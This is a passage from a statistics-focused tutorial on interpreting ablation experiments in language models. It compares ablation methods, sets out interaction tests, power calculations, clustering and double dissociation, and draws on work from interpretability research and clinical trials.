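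The average may also be a value that the component never produces. A head that outputs either −1 or 1 has a mean of 0, and later layers may respond to 0 unpredictably. Li and Janson point out that the mean is a good substitute when the later computation is roughly linear, but can be an arbitrarily poor one otherwise.

Some researchers avoid mean ablation because they can't find a suitable reference set. Park and colleagues studied long mathematical answers, which vary widely in length and in what the model is doing at each point. In a pilot, they mean-ablated five heads that had become active after training on reasoning and, separately, five heads from the original model. Both ablations lowered the score on a mathematics competition from about 60 to about 50. They decided that the method didn't distinguish groups of heads well enough, and zeroed the heads instead. But the two groups may have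 mattered equally, and a researcher who chooses a method because it separates them risks determining the result by that choice.

### Resample ablation

Resample ablation replaces the component's output with its output on another, randomly chosen input. Unlike the mean, this replacement is always a value that the component produces on some real input.

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) describes a simple way to replace a component's output on one input with its output on another. The network processes 25 inputs together, and the component's outputs are shifted by one input, so that each input receives its neighbor's output. In a category test, the other inputs in the batch are therefore the reference set. A batch containing only code supplies only outputs from code, while a mixed batch will often give a code input an output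 from prose.

Replacing a component's output can insert false information as well as remove true information. Li and Janson call these effects *spoofing* and *deletion*. In their example, a classifier relies entirely on one component to tell two inputs apart. Without that component's information, the classifier should assign 50% to each label, which gives a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the component instead supplies its value for the other input, the classifier is certain of the wrong label and the loss is infinite.

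Even in less extreme cases, resampling tends to raise the loss more than averaging does. In the table's example, resampling within each category would raise the loss by 0.20 nats instead of 0.10, because both the original and the replacement vary.

A related method, *counterfactual ablation*, replaces the component's output with its output on a matched input that differs only in the relevant detail, such as the same sentence with other names. This reduces spoofing because the replacement is consistent with the rest of the text. But it keeps the information the two inputs share, so it doesn't remove the component completely. It suits questions about names better than questions about code, since a Python function has no obvious counterpart in prose.

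### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson's method replaces the component's output with a constant and searches for the one that minimizes the ablated network's loss. It starts from the mean output and adjusts the value step by step. The resulting loss estimates how well the network could do without any information from the component about the current input.

No method that ignores the current input can give a lower expected loss than replacing the component's output with the best constant. Zero and mean ablation each use a single constant, so they can at most match it. Resampling uses randomly chosen values, so its expected loss is an average of the losses from each value, which can't be lower than the lowest of them. Because the best constant carries no information about the input, Li and Janson attribute any extra damage from the other methods to spoofing.

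They compared the methods on GPT-2's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks, using sentences in which the model must work out which of two people received something. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zeroing, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. So for a typical component, most of the damage measured by the usual methods came from the replacement value rather than from the missing information. Optimal ablation also ranked the components most similarly to counterfactual ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.59 for zeroing.

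They measured damage as the distance between the ablated and intact networks' predictions. This distance is never negative, so it counts every change as damage, even one that makes the right answer more likely. In that case, d would be negative.

Optimal ablation still requires the researcher to choose a reference set on which to fit the constant. A constant fitted on code may itself signal that the text is code, and one fitted on a mixture depends on the mixture's proportions. The researcher also has to measure the effect on inputs that weren't used to fit the constant.

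If replacing a head's output with the best constant still hurts performance on code, that is strong evidence that the network uses the information the head provides. But a small effect on prose under the same method is weaker evidence that prose doesn't need the head, because the constant may make up for part of what the head contributed. A harsher method, such as zeroing the output, is a more demanding test of whether prose needs the head.

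### Five mathematics heads, removed in two ways

In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared zero and mean ablation on the same heads across several kinds of task. They looked for heads that a model needs for mathematics, code, swearing or rhyming. Testing the heads one at a time would be slow, so they switched off random subsets and measured accuracy each time. They then estimated each head's contribution using a regression that assumes few heads matter.

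In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, they used 100 such subsets to choose five heads based on the model's performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. The table shows how much removing these heads changed accuracy, in percentage points, with the standard deviation across repeats in brackets. "General" is the average of four multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Condition | GSM8K | Arithmetic | General |
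|---|---|---|---|
| Intact accuracy | 78.5 | 85.3 | 71.7 |
| Five mathematics heads, zeroed | −40.6 (6.8) | −60.2 (4.3) | −1.0 (0.8) |
| Five mathematics heads, mean | −36.3 (5.9) | −55.4 (9.4) | −1.0 (0.5) |
| Five random heads | −6.0 (5.8) | +0.9 (3.9) | −1.1 |

The two methods agree closely, so an unusual reaction to zeros is unlikely to explain the result. Removing the mathematics heads also hurt performance on the general benchmarks no more than removing random heads did. Two of the five mathematics heads account for most of the damage, and earlier research had found that one attends to the first number in an expression and the other to the second. Together, these findings are good evidence for a category-specific effect.

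The result is weaker evidence that these heads serve only mathematics. Bair and colleagues first excluded what they call universal heads, which damage many tasks at once when removed. Removing a single universal head lowered scores by 77 points on GSM8K, 85 on arithmetic and 38 on the general benchmarks. The search for mathematics heads sometimes returned universal heads too, so the final five are specific partly because of this filtering. The detailed results also include no figures for performance on code after removing the mathematics heads, which is probably the most important comparison. The random heads used as a control did not have to come from the same layers as the mathematics heads, so the two groups were not fully matched.

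Zeroing and mean ablation are nearly the same intervention when a unit's average activation is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) removed the same units from seven language models using both methods. The resulting drops in performance correlated at 0.988 or above in five models, but at 0.77 in Gemma and 0.54 in GPT-2. In the five models with high correlations, the average activation was almost exactly zero, so the agreement between methods adds little evidence. Researchers should check how far apart the replacement values are before treating a second method as confirmation.

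*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) found no significant difference between zero and mean ablation in an image model, and only slightly more damage from resampling. Li and Subramani's conclusions about task specificity also held when they switched from zero to mean ablation.

In other cases the ablation method changes the conclusion. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) examined how small models copy a number from their written reasoning into the final answer. In Gemma, zeroing identified a single head whose removal lowered accuracy by 19.4 points, while mean ablation indicated that a group of heads mattered together. Someone who used only zeroing might have reported that one head does the copying.

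### What accuracy can hide

Bair and colleagues scored their models by accuracy, as many ablation studies do. Accuracy is easy to understand, but it can't fall below a floor, which is zero for open questions and usually chance level for multiple choice. Huang found that the intact GPT-2 answered no simple additions correctly. If additions were the comparison category, removing any head would appear to have no effect on them, and a head that mattered for another category would appear to serve only that category.

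Accuracy can also fail to show a loss when it starts near 100%. GPT-2 scored 99.5% on a task that required it to repeat a word from earlier in the text. If removing a head lowers the probability of the right word from 0.95 to 0.60, that word is still the most likely, and accuracy doesn't change. Log probability could still fall on both of Huang's tasks, where it averaged −7.44 on the additions and −0.83 on the copying.

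Floor effects can also hide losses in research on human memory. In *Rate of forgetting is independent of initial degree of learning*, 9 of the 20 people who had studied the material only twice scored zero after a week. The paper acknowledges that this floor may have hidden faster forgetting in that group.

The drop in an answer's total log probability usually grows with the number of tokens in the answer, so a category with longer answers can show a larger effect even if the damage to each token is the same. Averaging the drop over tokens avoids this.

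### Interactions that depend on the scale

The floor and the ceiling are extreme cases of a more general problem, which is that the same change in logits can lower accuracy by different amounts depending on how accurate the model was to begin with. Suppose a model answers by sampling, and removing a head lowers the logit of the correct answer by exactly one on every question, leaving the other logits alone. The *log odds* of the correct answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is its probability, then fall by one as well. If the model has a 95% chance of being right on each question in one category, the odds fall from 19 to about 7, and accuracy falls to 87.5%. If it has a 60% chance on each question in another, the odds fall from 1.5 to about 0.55, and accuracy falls to 35.6%. The table adds a third category, where the chance is 5%.

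| Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss in accuracy (points) | Loss in log probability (nats) | Loss in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 87.5% | 7.5 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 35.6% | 24.4 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 1.9% | 3.1 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The head has the same effect on the logits in all three categories. It appears to serve mainly the second category when the loss is measured in accuracy, mainly the third when it is measured in log probability, and all three equally when it is measured in log odds. Log probability avoids the floor, but it can still produce an interaction merely because one category is harder for the model than another.

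Psychologists have known about this for decades. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, argued that how often people respond correctly in an experiment is interesting only for what it reveals about an underlying quantity, such as the strength of a memory. Interpreting an interaction, he argued, requires knowing how response rates relate to that quantity. Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, explain that two additive effects can look like an interaction if the relationship is nonlinear. In the table, the difficulty of the category and the removal of the head have additive effects on log odds, and converting log odds to accuracy creates the interaction.

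Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) returned to Loftus's problem in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, with examples from research on forgetting and aging. They call an interaction *removable* if changing the scale can make it disappear, which is possible when the lines on a graph of the results don't cross. *Illustrations of interactions needed when investigating sleep* adds that changing the scale can also create an interaction. It advises caution about removable interactions in the proportion of correct answers, even when they are statistically significant.

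Some results hold on every scale that keeps scores in the same order. If accuracy falls from 95% to 40% on code and from 60% to 55% on prose, code lost more on every such scale, because it began above prose and ended below it. If both categories begin at the same score, the one that ends lower has lost more, which is another reason to match inputs on difficulty. If removing the head leaves the score on prose exactly unchanged, no rescaling can create an effect there. The choice of scale therefore matters less for a claim that the head serves only one category than for a claim that one category loses more, although the equivalence margin for the exclusive claim is still a number on a particular scale.

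These rules apply when each category has one score before the removal and one after. Averages over inputs of mixed difficulty can behave differently, so the researcher should calculate d on two scales for every input and report both interactions. Log probability and log odds are a sensible pair, because training optimizes log probability and log odds remove the distortion in the table. But log odds grow without limit as a probability approaches one, so the researcher should check whether a few extremely confident predictions dominate the average.

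If the interaction has the same sign on both scales and chance can't explain either result, the claim that the head does more for the category is much safer. If the interaction appears only in log probability, removing the head does raise the model's loss more on that category, which may be all someone planning an edit needs to know. But this doesn't show that the head does more for the category, because an equal change in the logits inside and outside the category could produce the whole difference.

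## Testing whether the loss differs between two categories

Testing the ablation effects in each category separately doesn't show whether the loss differs between categories. Suppose that removing a head causes a statistically significant loss on code, which by convention means a p-value below 0.05, but no significant loss on prose. These results don't establish that the head matters more for code, because neither p-value comes from a comparison of code with prose. Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern made this point in a 2006 paper titled *The difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant*.

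The mistake is common even in leading journals. Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, read 513 articles on the brain and behavior and found 157 that needed to compare two effects. Of these, 78 tested the difference correctly and 79 relied at least once on the separate p-values. Among 120 further articles on cells and molecules, none compared effects correctly and at least 25 made the error. In about a third of the 79, the missing test would clearly have been significant, so not all of the conclusions were wrong.

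One of their illustrations closely resembles an ablation study. Researchers damage three neighboring brain areas, find that damage to only one of them significantly slows animals in a water maze, and conclude that this area has a specific role in spatial memory. To support that conclusion, they would have to show that damage there slows the animals more than damage to the other two areas does.

The current reporting guideline for medical trials also calls it incorrect to infer a subgroup effect from one significant and one non-significant p-value. In *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) want trials to report the estimated difference between subgroups with a confidence interval. Many trials have not even tested for that difference. In one survey they cite, 35 of 50 trial reports included subgroup analyses, but only 42% of those used an interaction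 test. In a survey of surgical trials, only 6% of 54 subgroup analyses used one.

### The interaction test

Suppose a researcher measures d on 400 code inputs and 400 prose inputs for a head with a smaller effect than the earlier examples, and the standard deviation of d is 0.4 nats in each category. Each category's mean then has a standard error of 0.4/√400 = 0.020 nats.

| | Mean loss (nats) | Standard error | p-value |
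|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.003 |
| Prose | 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.13 |
| Code minus prose | 0.030 | 0.028 | 0.29 |

The interaction test in the third row does not show that the head serves code, although the first two rows seem to. The standard error of the difference is √(0.020² + 0.020²) = 0.028. The observed difference is only about one standard error from zero, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.025 to 0.085.

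That interval includes zero, but it also includes a difference larger than the whole effect on code, so the researcher can't claim that the head affects the two categories equally. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* warns that trials are rarely large enough to detect interactions, so a non-significant test can give a false sense of consistency.

P-values of 0.003 and 0.13 can come from effects that the data barely distinguish. In *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), Gelman works through a similar pair, 0.005 and 0.2, which correspond to estimates 2.8 and 1.3 standard errors from zero. If the estimates come from two identical experiments, the difference between them is only 1.1 times its own standard error, so two runs of the same experiment could easily produce both.

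Horgan (2021), in *p value variability and subgroup testing*, calculates how often this misleads people. He takes a study with an 80% chance of detecting an effect, splits it into two equal subgroups, and assumes the effect is the same in both. Each subgroup then has about a 50% chance of a significant result, so exactly one is significant 50% of the time. Likewise, if removing the head raised the loss by 0.040 nats in both categories, about half of studies with the same power would find a significant increase in only one of them.

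In *Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials*, Brookes, Whitley and colleagues (2001) simulated trials in which the subgroups did not differ. The interaction test wrongly found a difference in 5% of them, the expected rate. Testing each subgroup separately suggested a difference in 7% to 66%, depending on whether the treatment worked overall. Separate tests can also hide a real difference. With enough data, effects of 0.30 nats on code and 0.10 nats on prose are both highly significant, though the first is three times the second.

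A chart can mislead in the same way if it shows the average log probability before and after the ablation, with an error bar on each value. Readers can't judge the interaction from those bars because, as Nieuwenhuis and colleagues explain, they ignore the correlation between repeated measurements. That correlation is very strong when the same text goes through nearly the same network twice. The chart should instead show the mean of d in each category with its standard error.

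### How much data an interaction needs

The *power* of a test is its probability of giving a significant result when the true effect has a stated size. For 80% power, the true effect has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero: 1.96 to reach the significance threshold, plus 0.84 so that 80% of estimates fall beyond it. Detecting a true difference of 0.030 nats therefore requires a standard error of 0.030/2.8 = 0.0107. With n inputs per category, the standard error is √(2 × 0.4²/n), so n has to be about 2,800, seven times as many as the researcher used.

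With 400 inputs per category, the power to detect a true difference of 0.030 is only about 19%. A significant result would also exaggerate the difference, because an estimate has to exceed 0.055 to be significant.

Interactions usually need more data than average effects. Let N be the total number of inputs, half of them code and half prose, and let σ be the standard deviation of d. The average effect uses all N inputs, so its standard error is σ/√N. The interaction compares two means from N/2 inputs each, so its standard error is

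√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N.

The standard error of the interaction is twice that of the average effect. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, detecting an interaction as large as the average effect with the same power takes 2² = 4 times the data. Detecting one half as large takes (2 × 2)² = 16 times. Gelman derived the figure of 16 for ordinary trials in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018). Both of his standard errors are larger than these, because a trial can't compare the same person's outcomes with and without treatment, but their ratio is also two.

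In a 2023 post with the same title, he explained how the rule depends on the pattern of effects. The table applies his reasoning to ablation.

| D(code) | D(prose) | Average | Interaction | Data needed, relative to the average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.040 | 0.000 | 0.020 | 0.040 | The same |
| 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 4 times |
| 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 16 times |
| 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.004 | 100 times |

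Brookes and colleagues found the same figures by simulation. Detecting an interaction as large as the overall effect takes 4 times the sample size, and detecting one less than a fifth as large takes at least 100 times. A follow-up, *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials* (Brookes and colleagues, 2004), reports that a trial with 80% power for the overall effect has 29% power for an interaction of the same size. Gelman calculates 10% power for an interaction half as large as the overall effect, and the significant estimates would average more than three times the true value.

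He regards the third row as typical of psychology and medicine, where a treatment that works usually works to some degree for everyone. A researcher who says that a head serves only code is predicting the first row. In that case, enough data to detect the head's average effect is also enough to detect the interaction, so a lack of data is a poor explanation for failing to find it.

Researchers who planned their sample around code alone and added prose later need more than an equally large second group, according to the research-methods blog Data Colada. If the original study had 80% power, the comparison has 51%, even when the effect vanishes completely in the second group, because that group's mean has its own sampling error. To reach 80% power, the comparison needs twice as many inputs in each category, or four times as many if 30% of the effect remains. A few thousand more passages of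 code are usually easy to get for a language model, so the larger sample is more of a problem for rare categories and for prompts that someone has to write by hand.

### The same test as a regression or a permutation

A regression gives the same answer and is easier to extend. Let *code* equal 1 for code inputs and 0 for prose, and fit

d = b₀ + b₁ × code + error.

Here b₀ is the average loss on prose, 0.030, and b₁ is the interaction, also 0.030. A researcher can add terms for passage length or other properties that differ between the categories. If the claim is about a continuous property, such as bracket density, that property can replace the code label. Hopewell and colleagues prefer this to splitting a continuous variable at an arbitrary point, which discards information.

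Statistics textbooks usually write the model with the raw outcome and an explicit interaction term:

log p = b₀ + b₁ × ablated + b₂ × code + b₃ × ablated × code + error.

Log probability falls when the ablation does damage, so b₃ is −0.030, the interaction with its sign reversed. With this coding, b₁ is the effect of the ablation on prose alone, not its overall effect. Coding both variables as −0.5 and 0.5 makes b₁ the average effect over the two categories and leaves b₃ unchanged.

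This version also needs a separate intercept for each input, because every input appears twice, once with the component intact and once with it ablated. Without these intercepts, the analysis ignores this pairing. If log p varies between inputs with a standard deviation of 2 nats, the standard error of the interaction then rises from 0.028 to about 0.20, which makes the test almost useless.

Ordinary regression assumes that d is equally variable in both categories. Brookes and colleagues found the interaction test robust to most changes in their simulations, but not to a change in one subgroup's variance. The problem is worst when the smaller category is more variable. With 100 code inputs whose standard deviation is 0.8 and 1,000 prose inputs whose standard deviation is 0.2, the correct standard error is 0.080, but a regression that pools the variances gives 0.032. Most statistical software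 offers standard errors that allow for unequal variances, and there is little reason not to use them.

A *permutation test* relies less on formulas. The researcher shuffles the labels "code" and "prose" among the 800 values of d, recalculates the difference between the means, and repeats this 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffled differences at least as far from zero as the original difference. In the worked example, it should be close to 0.29.

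For example, suppose d is 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 on three code inputs and 0.3, 0.1 and 0.0 on three prose inputs. There are 20 ways to label three of the six values as code. Only the real labeling and the one that swaps the two categories give a difference this large, so the p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. This is the smallest p-value possible with three inputs in each category.

The researcher has to shuffle the category labels. Swapping "intact" and "ablated" within each input would instead test whether the head has any effect at all. Strictly, shuffling the categories tests whether d has the same distribution in both, so a difference in spread can also produce a small p-value. Dividing the difference between categories by its standard error, in both the real data and each shuffle, largely solves this.

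### Prompts that share a template

All these calculations assume that the inputs are independent, but prompts from one template are not. If forty prompts describe one person giving another a drink and differ only in the names, removing a head will probably have a similar effect on all forty, so they provide much less information than forty unrelated sentences would.

The loss of information depends on the *intraclass correlation*, ρ, which is the correlation between the values of d for two prompts from the same template. With m prompts per template, the variance of the mean grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Suppose the 400 code inputs came from 10 templates with 40 prompts each, and ρ is 0.2. The factor is 1 + 39 × 0.2 = 8.8, so the 400 prompts carry as much information as about 45 independent ones. The standard error of D(code) rises from 0.020 to 0.059, which puts the loss of 0.060 only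 about one standard error from zero. More prompts from the same 10 templates could never carry more information than 50 independent ones, so the researcher needs more templates.

The same problem arises when d comes from individual tokens. Two hundred tokens from one file share an author, a topic and many variable names, so it is safer to count files than tokens.

The simplest remedy is to average d within each template and analyze the averages as the data. *Clustered standard errors* make a similar correction within a regression. This method sums the errors within each template before squaring them, so errors in the same direction accumulate. It tends to understate the uncertainty when there are few templates. In a permutation test, the researcher shuffles the labels of whole templates. As in the tiny example, three templates on each side can't give a p-value below 0.10, however many prompts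 each template generates.

A *mixed-effects model* includes the templates explicitly:

d = b₀ + b₁ × code + u + error,

where u is a *random intercept*, an amount by which all the prompts from one template lie above or below the average. The model estimates how much u varies and takes that into account in the standard error of b₁. Some templates can serve both categories, for example when a researcher puts women's names and men's names into the same sentences. The difference between the categories may then itself vary from one template to another, and the model needs a second random term for that, called a *random slope*. Without one, it will usually be too confident that the result extends to new templates.

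The study in *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) has several kinds of dependence at once. Rivière and Trott looked for attention heads that help a model separate the senses of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They used models from the Pythia family, whose developers published copies saved throughout training. They tested the models on 504 sentence pairs for which people had rated how closely related the two uses of the word were. They scored each model by R², the share of the variation in those ratings explained by distances between the model's internal vectors.

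Each word appears in four sentences, which make six pairs, so the 504 pairs cover only 84 words. Pairs for the same word also share sentences. Treating the pairs as independent could understate the standard errors by a factor of up to about √6, or 2.4, from the grouping by word alone.

In the smallest model, which has 14 million parameters, disabling two heads that attend to the clarifying word lowered R² by an average of 0.03 more than disabling two other heads in the same layer, with a standard error of 0.001. The average is over copies of the model from across its training. A difference of 0.03 is large for this model, whose R² was 0.15 at the end of training.

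The standard error is harder to trust. It comes from an ordinary regression with the saved copies as data points, but each copy develops from the one before, so neighboring copies are far from independent. All the copies were also tested on the same 84 words, so the standard error doesn't reflect how much the result would change with other words. Rivière and Trott did fit a mixed-effects model in a separate analysis of word order, with a random intercept for each training run they compared.

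R² is calculated from the whole set of pairs, so individual pairs have no value of d to put into such a model. A researcher could instead draw 84 words at random with replacement, keep each word's pairs together, and recalculate the difference in R². Repeating this many times would show how much the result depends on the choice of words.

The paper's ablations compare two groups of heads on one category. The paper acknowledges that this leaves open whether the heads serve ambiguous words or any noun with a modifier, as in "marinated pork". An interaction test could answer this by measuring d on the text after both kinds of noun, with a random intercept for each noun.

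### Differences and ratios

Researchers sometimes report that a component matters "twenty times more" for one category than for another. In the worked example, the ratio of the two effects is 0.060/0.030 = 2. But the effect on prose has a standard error of 0.020, so another sample could easily have given an estimate of 0.003 or −0.003. The ratio would then have been 20 or −20, while the difference would have been 0.057 or 0.063.

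The true effect on prose could be zero, so these data put no upper limit on the ratio. This is a particular problem for claims that a component serves only one category. Such claims predict a denominator close to zero, so the ratio becomes less informative the closer they are to being true.

Barez and colleagues keep their specificity score between 0 and 1 by taking the target's share of the summed effects, but noise alone can still produce a high score. If a head has no true effect on code or prose, and both effects are measured with equal error, its score for code will exceed 0.9 about 7% of the time when prose is the only control. In a model with 1,000 such heads, about 70 would look highly specific to code.

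Rivière and Trott reported both measures, which sometimes gave different p-values. In a larger Pythia model, zeroing the attention weights of the chosen heads lowered R² by 0.001 more than zeroing those of the control heads, with a p-value of 0.001. When they expressed the damage as a fraction of the intact score, the p-value was 0.05. When they instead reset the heads to their weights from the start of training, the fraction gave the smaller p-value. Neither measure is always more sensitive, so the researcher should choose one before seeing the results.

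Ratios are useful when the denominator is safely above zero. Hopewell and colleagues recommend giving both relative and absolute effects for yes-or-no outcomes in trials, since a large relative effect on a rare outcome may matter little in practice. The loss in nats already compares the probability of the right answer before and after the ablation as a ratio, which is safer because a softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero. A loss of 0.060 nats means the typical probability falls by about 6%.

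### Double dissociation

Even a clear interaction may only mean that one category is easier to disrupt than the other. If code depends on long chains of exact matches, removing almost any head might hurt performance on code more than on prose. Neuropsychologists faced the same problem with brain injuries. A patient who can name tools but not animals may have lost something specific to animals, or animals may just be harder to name. Researchers therefore looked for a second patient with the opposite pattern, and called the pair a *double dissociation*.

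For a network, the equivalent is one component whose removal hurts code more and another whose removal hurts prose more. "More" can mean that removing a component hurts one category more than the other, or that it hurts a category more than removing the other component does. The table gives the losses in nats for three invented pairs of heads.

| Pair | Head 1: code | Head 1: prose | Head 2: code | Head 2: prose | Could general damage explain it? |
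|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.60 | Yes |
| B | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | No |
| C | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 | No |

In pair A, the category that suffers more depends on which head is removed. But removing head 2 harms both categories more than removing head 1 does, so head 2 may just be more important. Perhaps mild damage affects code first, and prose deteriorates faster once the damage is severe. The heads would then differ only in how much damage their removal does.

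That explanation fails for pairs B and C, where head 1 matters more than head 2 for code but less for prose. If the heads differed only in overall importance, the more important one would matter more in both categories. This holds however fragile code is, and for any relationship between damage and loss in which more damage never means less loss.

It also avoids much of the trouble with scales. Each comparison is between two heads on the same inputs, starting from the same intact performance. Rescaling the category scores doesn't change the result of either comparison as long as the scores keep their order, even if code and prose need different rescalings. Averages over inputs of mixed difficulty can still change order, so repeating the test in log odds is worthwhile.

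The researcher should compare the two heads separately in each category and require both differences to be significant. Each comparison is a paired test, because every input has a loss for head 1 and a loss for head 2. The intact run cancels out of the difference, leaving the log probability without one head minus the log probability without the other. A single test of the combined interaction isn't enough. Suppose removing head 1 raises the loss by 0.30 nats on code and 0.10 on prose, while removing head 2 raises it by 0.10 on both. The interaction is 0.20 and could be highly significant, even though the heads matter equally for prose. The same design extends to many categories, as in the crossed ablation of 46 tasks discussed later with the claims about language models.

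Confounders can still explain a double dissociation. For example, the pattern in pair C would appear if head 1 handled brackets and head 2 handled pronouns. A double dissociation also doesn't show that an effect is exclusive, since both heads in pair B serve both categories.

The best-known objection comes from studies that deliberately damaged small neural networks. In *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995), David Plaut studied a network that pronounced words by way of their meanings. Damage to the connections from spelling to meaning mainly impaired abstract words, while severe damage to the connections that cleaned up a partly correct meaning mainly impaired concrete words. Yet both sets of connections took part in reading all words, so neither was a module for one kind of word. Concrete words relied more on the clean-up connections because they had richer meanings in the network,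 and abstract words relied more on the route from spelling to meaning.

This is a serious objection to inferring separate modules from a double dissociation, as many neuropsychologists had done, but a much weaker objection to claims about category-specific effects. The two sets of connections did matter to different degrees for the two kinds of word, and the ablations measured that correctly. It would have been a mistake to call one set the "abstract word" component, because its function was more general and abstract words just depended on it more.

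Plaut's second objection is more troubling for ablation studies. He damaged the same part of the network many times, each time removing the same proportion of connections at random, and the effects on the two kinds of word varied considerably. Juola and Plunkett made a similar argument in *Why double dissociations don't mean much* (1998), using a network that learned to inflect both nouns and verbs. Most random lesions did similar harm to nouns and verbs, but the extreme cases looked like a double dissociation. Someone who saw only two extreme cases, as a neurologist might, could easily mistake them for evidence of separate systems.

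Testing more inputs won't fix this, because disabling a random set of connections can have a real tendency to hurt performance on verbs more. The solution is to compare the chosen components with many matched controls. A researcher with a copy of the network can do this thousands of times, which a neurologist can't do with patients.

Network size may also matter. Bullinaria and Chater argued in *Connectionist modelling: implications for cognitive neuropsychology* (1995) that some double dissociations in damaged networks were artifacts of small scale, where a few units or connections can strongly affect particular items. In larger networks that spread the work over many units, they found that random damage consistently hurt irregular items more than regular ones, without the reverse pattern. An accidental double dissociation is therefore less likely when a researcher removes many units at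 random from a large model. The finding is less reassuring about single heads chosen from a thousand candidates because their effects looked unusual.

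## Comparing many categories at once

The interaction test compares two categories that the researcher named in advance. Often nobody has made a prediction. The researcher removes a head, measures the loss on several kinds of text, and looks for one that stands out. Suppose six categories give these average losses in nats, each from 400 inputs and with a standard error of 0.02:

| Recipes | Code | News | Fiction | Legal text | Mathematics |
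|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The loss on recipes is nearly twice the average of 0.05, so it would be easy to report that the head serves recipes.

### Three measures of spread

The researcher should first check whether the six effects differ by more than sampling error would produce. *Cochran's Q*, which medical researchers use to compare the results of separate trials, adds up the squared distances from the average, measured in standard errors:

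Q = Σ (Dᵢ − D̄)² / SEᵢ²

Here Dᵢ is the ablation effect in category i, and D̄ is an average that gives more weight to more precise estimates. In the example, the squared distances add to 0.0022, and dividing by 0.02² gives Q = 5.5. If the head mattered equally for all six categories, Q would average 5, the number of categories minus one (the *degrees of freedom*). It would reach 5.5 or more about 36% of the time, so the p-value is 0.36.

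*I-squared* is (Q − degrees of freedom)/Q, or zero if that is negative. In the example it is 0.5/5.5, or about 9%. It estimates the fraction of the variance among the estimates that comes from true differences rather than sampling error (von Hippel, 2015, *The heterogeneity statistic I2 can be biased in small meta-analyses*).

The *between-category variance*, τ², is the variance of the true effects. When the standard errors are equal, a simple estimate is the variance of the six results minus the squared standard error, which gives 0.00044 − 0.00040 = 0.00004. Its square root, τ, is about 0.006 nats, which is roughly how far a typical category's true effect lies from the average.

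Only τ is in nats, so it is the measure to compare with an equivalence margin. A small p-value for Q is evidence that the categories differ, but it doesn't measure how much. According to *Reflections on the I-squared index for measuring inconsistency in meta-analysis* (Higgins and López-López, 2025), I-squared doesn't measure this either, although many people read it as if it did. The paper also shows that I-squared depends on the choice of formula, ranging from 47% to 94% for the same 13 trials of a tuberculosis vaccine. None of the three measures identifies the category that differs.

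The Q test also assumes that the errors in different categories are independent. If the categories are translations of the same sentences, as in the data that Verma and colleagues used, an unusual sentence will often shift the results for several languages in the same direction, and Q will tend to be too small. Shuffling the language labels among the translations of each sentence gives a more accurate p-value.

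### The category that came out on top

Comparing recipes directly with the other five categories seems to contradict Q. Those five average 0.042, so the difference is 0.048. Its standard error is √(0.02² + 0.02²/5) = 0.022, and the p-value is about 0.03.

That p-value would be correct if the researcher had predicted that recipes would stand out. But the researcher chose recipes because they had the largest loss, and any of the six categories could have had the largest loss by chance. Multiplying the p-value by six to correct for this gives 0.17. A permutation test can account for the choice more directly if, after each shuffle, the researcher measures the gap for whichever category is now furthest from the rest.

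The estimate of 0.09 is probably too high as well, because a category is more likely to come first if sampling error has pushed its estimate up. *Partial pooling* corrects for this by moving each estimate toward the average:

pooled estimate = D̄ + (Dᵢ − D̄) × τ²/(τ² + SEᵢ²)

In the example, the fraction is 0.00004/0.00044, or 9%, so each category keeps 9% of its distance from the average. The estimate for recipes falls from 0.09 to 0.054, and the one for fiction rises from 0.03 to 0.048. The fraction equals I-squared here because all the standard errors are the same. With unequal standard errors, the least precise estimates move furthest toward the average.

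Pooling does little to hide the effect of a head that serves only one category, if the effect is large and the data are precise. For example, if the loss were 0.30 on recipes and zero on the other five categories, with the same standard errors, τ would be about 0.12 and the pooled estimate for recipes would be 0.293.

A *prediction interval* describes the likely true effect in a new category. *Effects of exercise on physical function and pain*, a review of arthritis trials, uses one to estimate what researchers might find if they ran another trial in a similar population. The formula is

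D̄ ± t × √(τ² + SE(D̄)²),

where t is about 2.8 for six categories. The standard error of the average, allowing for τ, is 0.0086, so the interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.08 nats. The 95% confidence interval for the average is narrower, from 0.033 to 0.067, because it doesn't include the variation between categories.

The prediction interval applies only to categories that resemble the six in the study, so it would be of little use for Chinese poetry. It also assumes that the true effects follow a bell curve. If the head served only recipes, with a loss of 0.30 there and zero elsewhere, the interval would run from −0.31 to 0.41, which doesn't describe recipes or the other categories.

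### Too few categories or very many inputs

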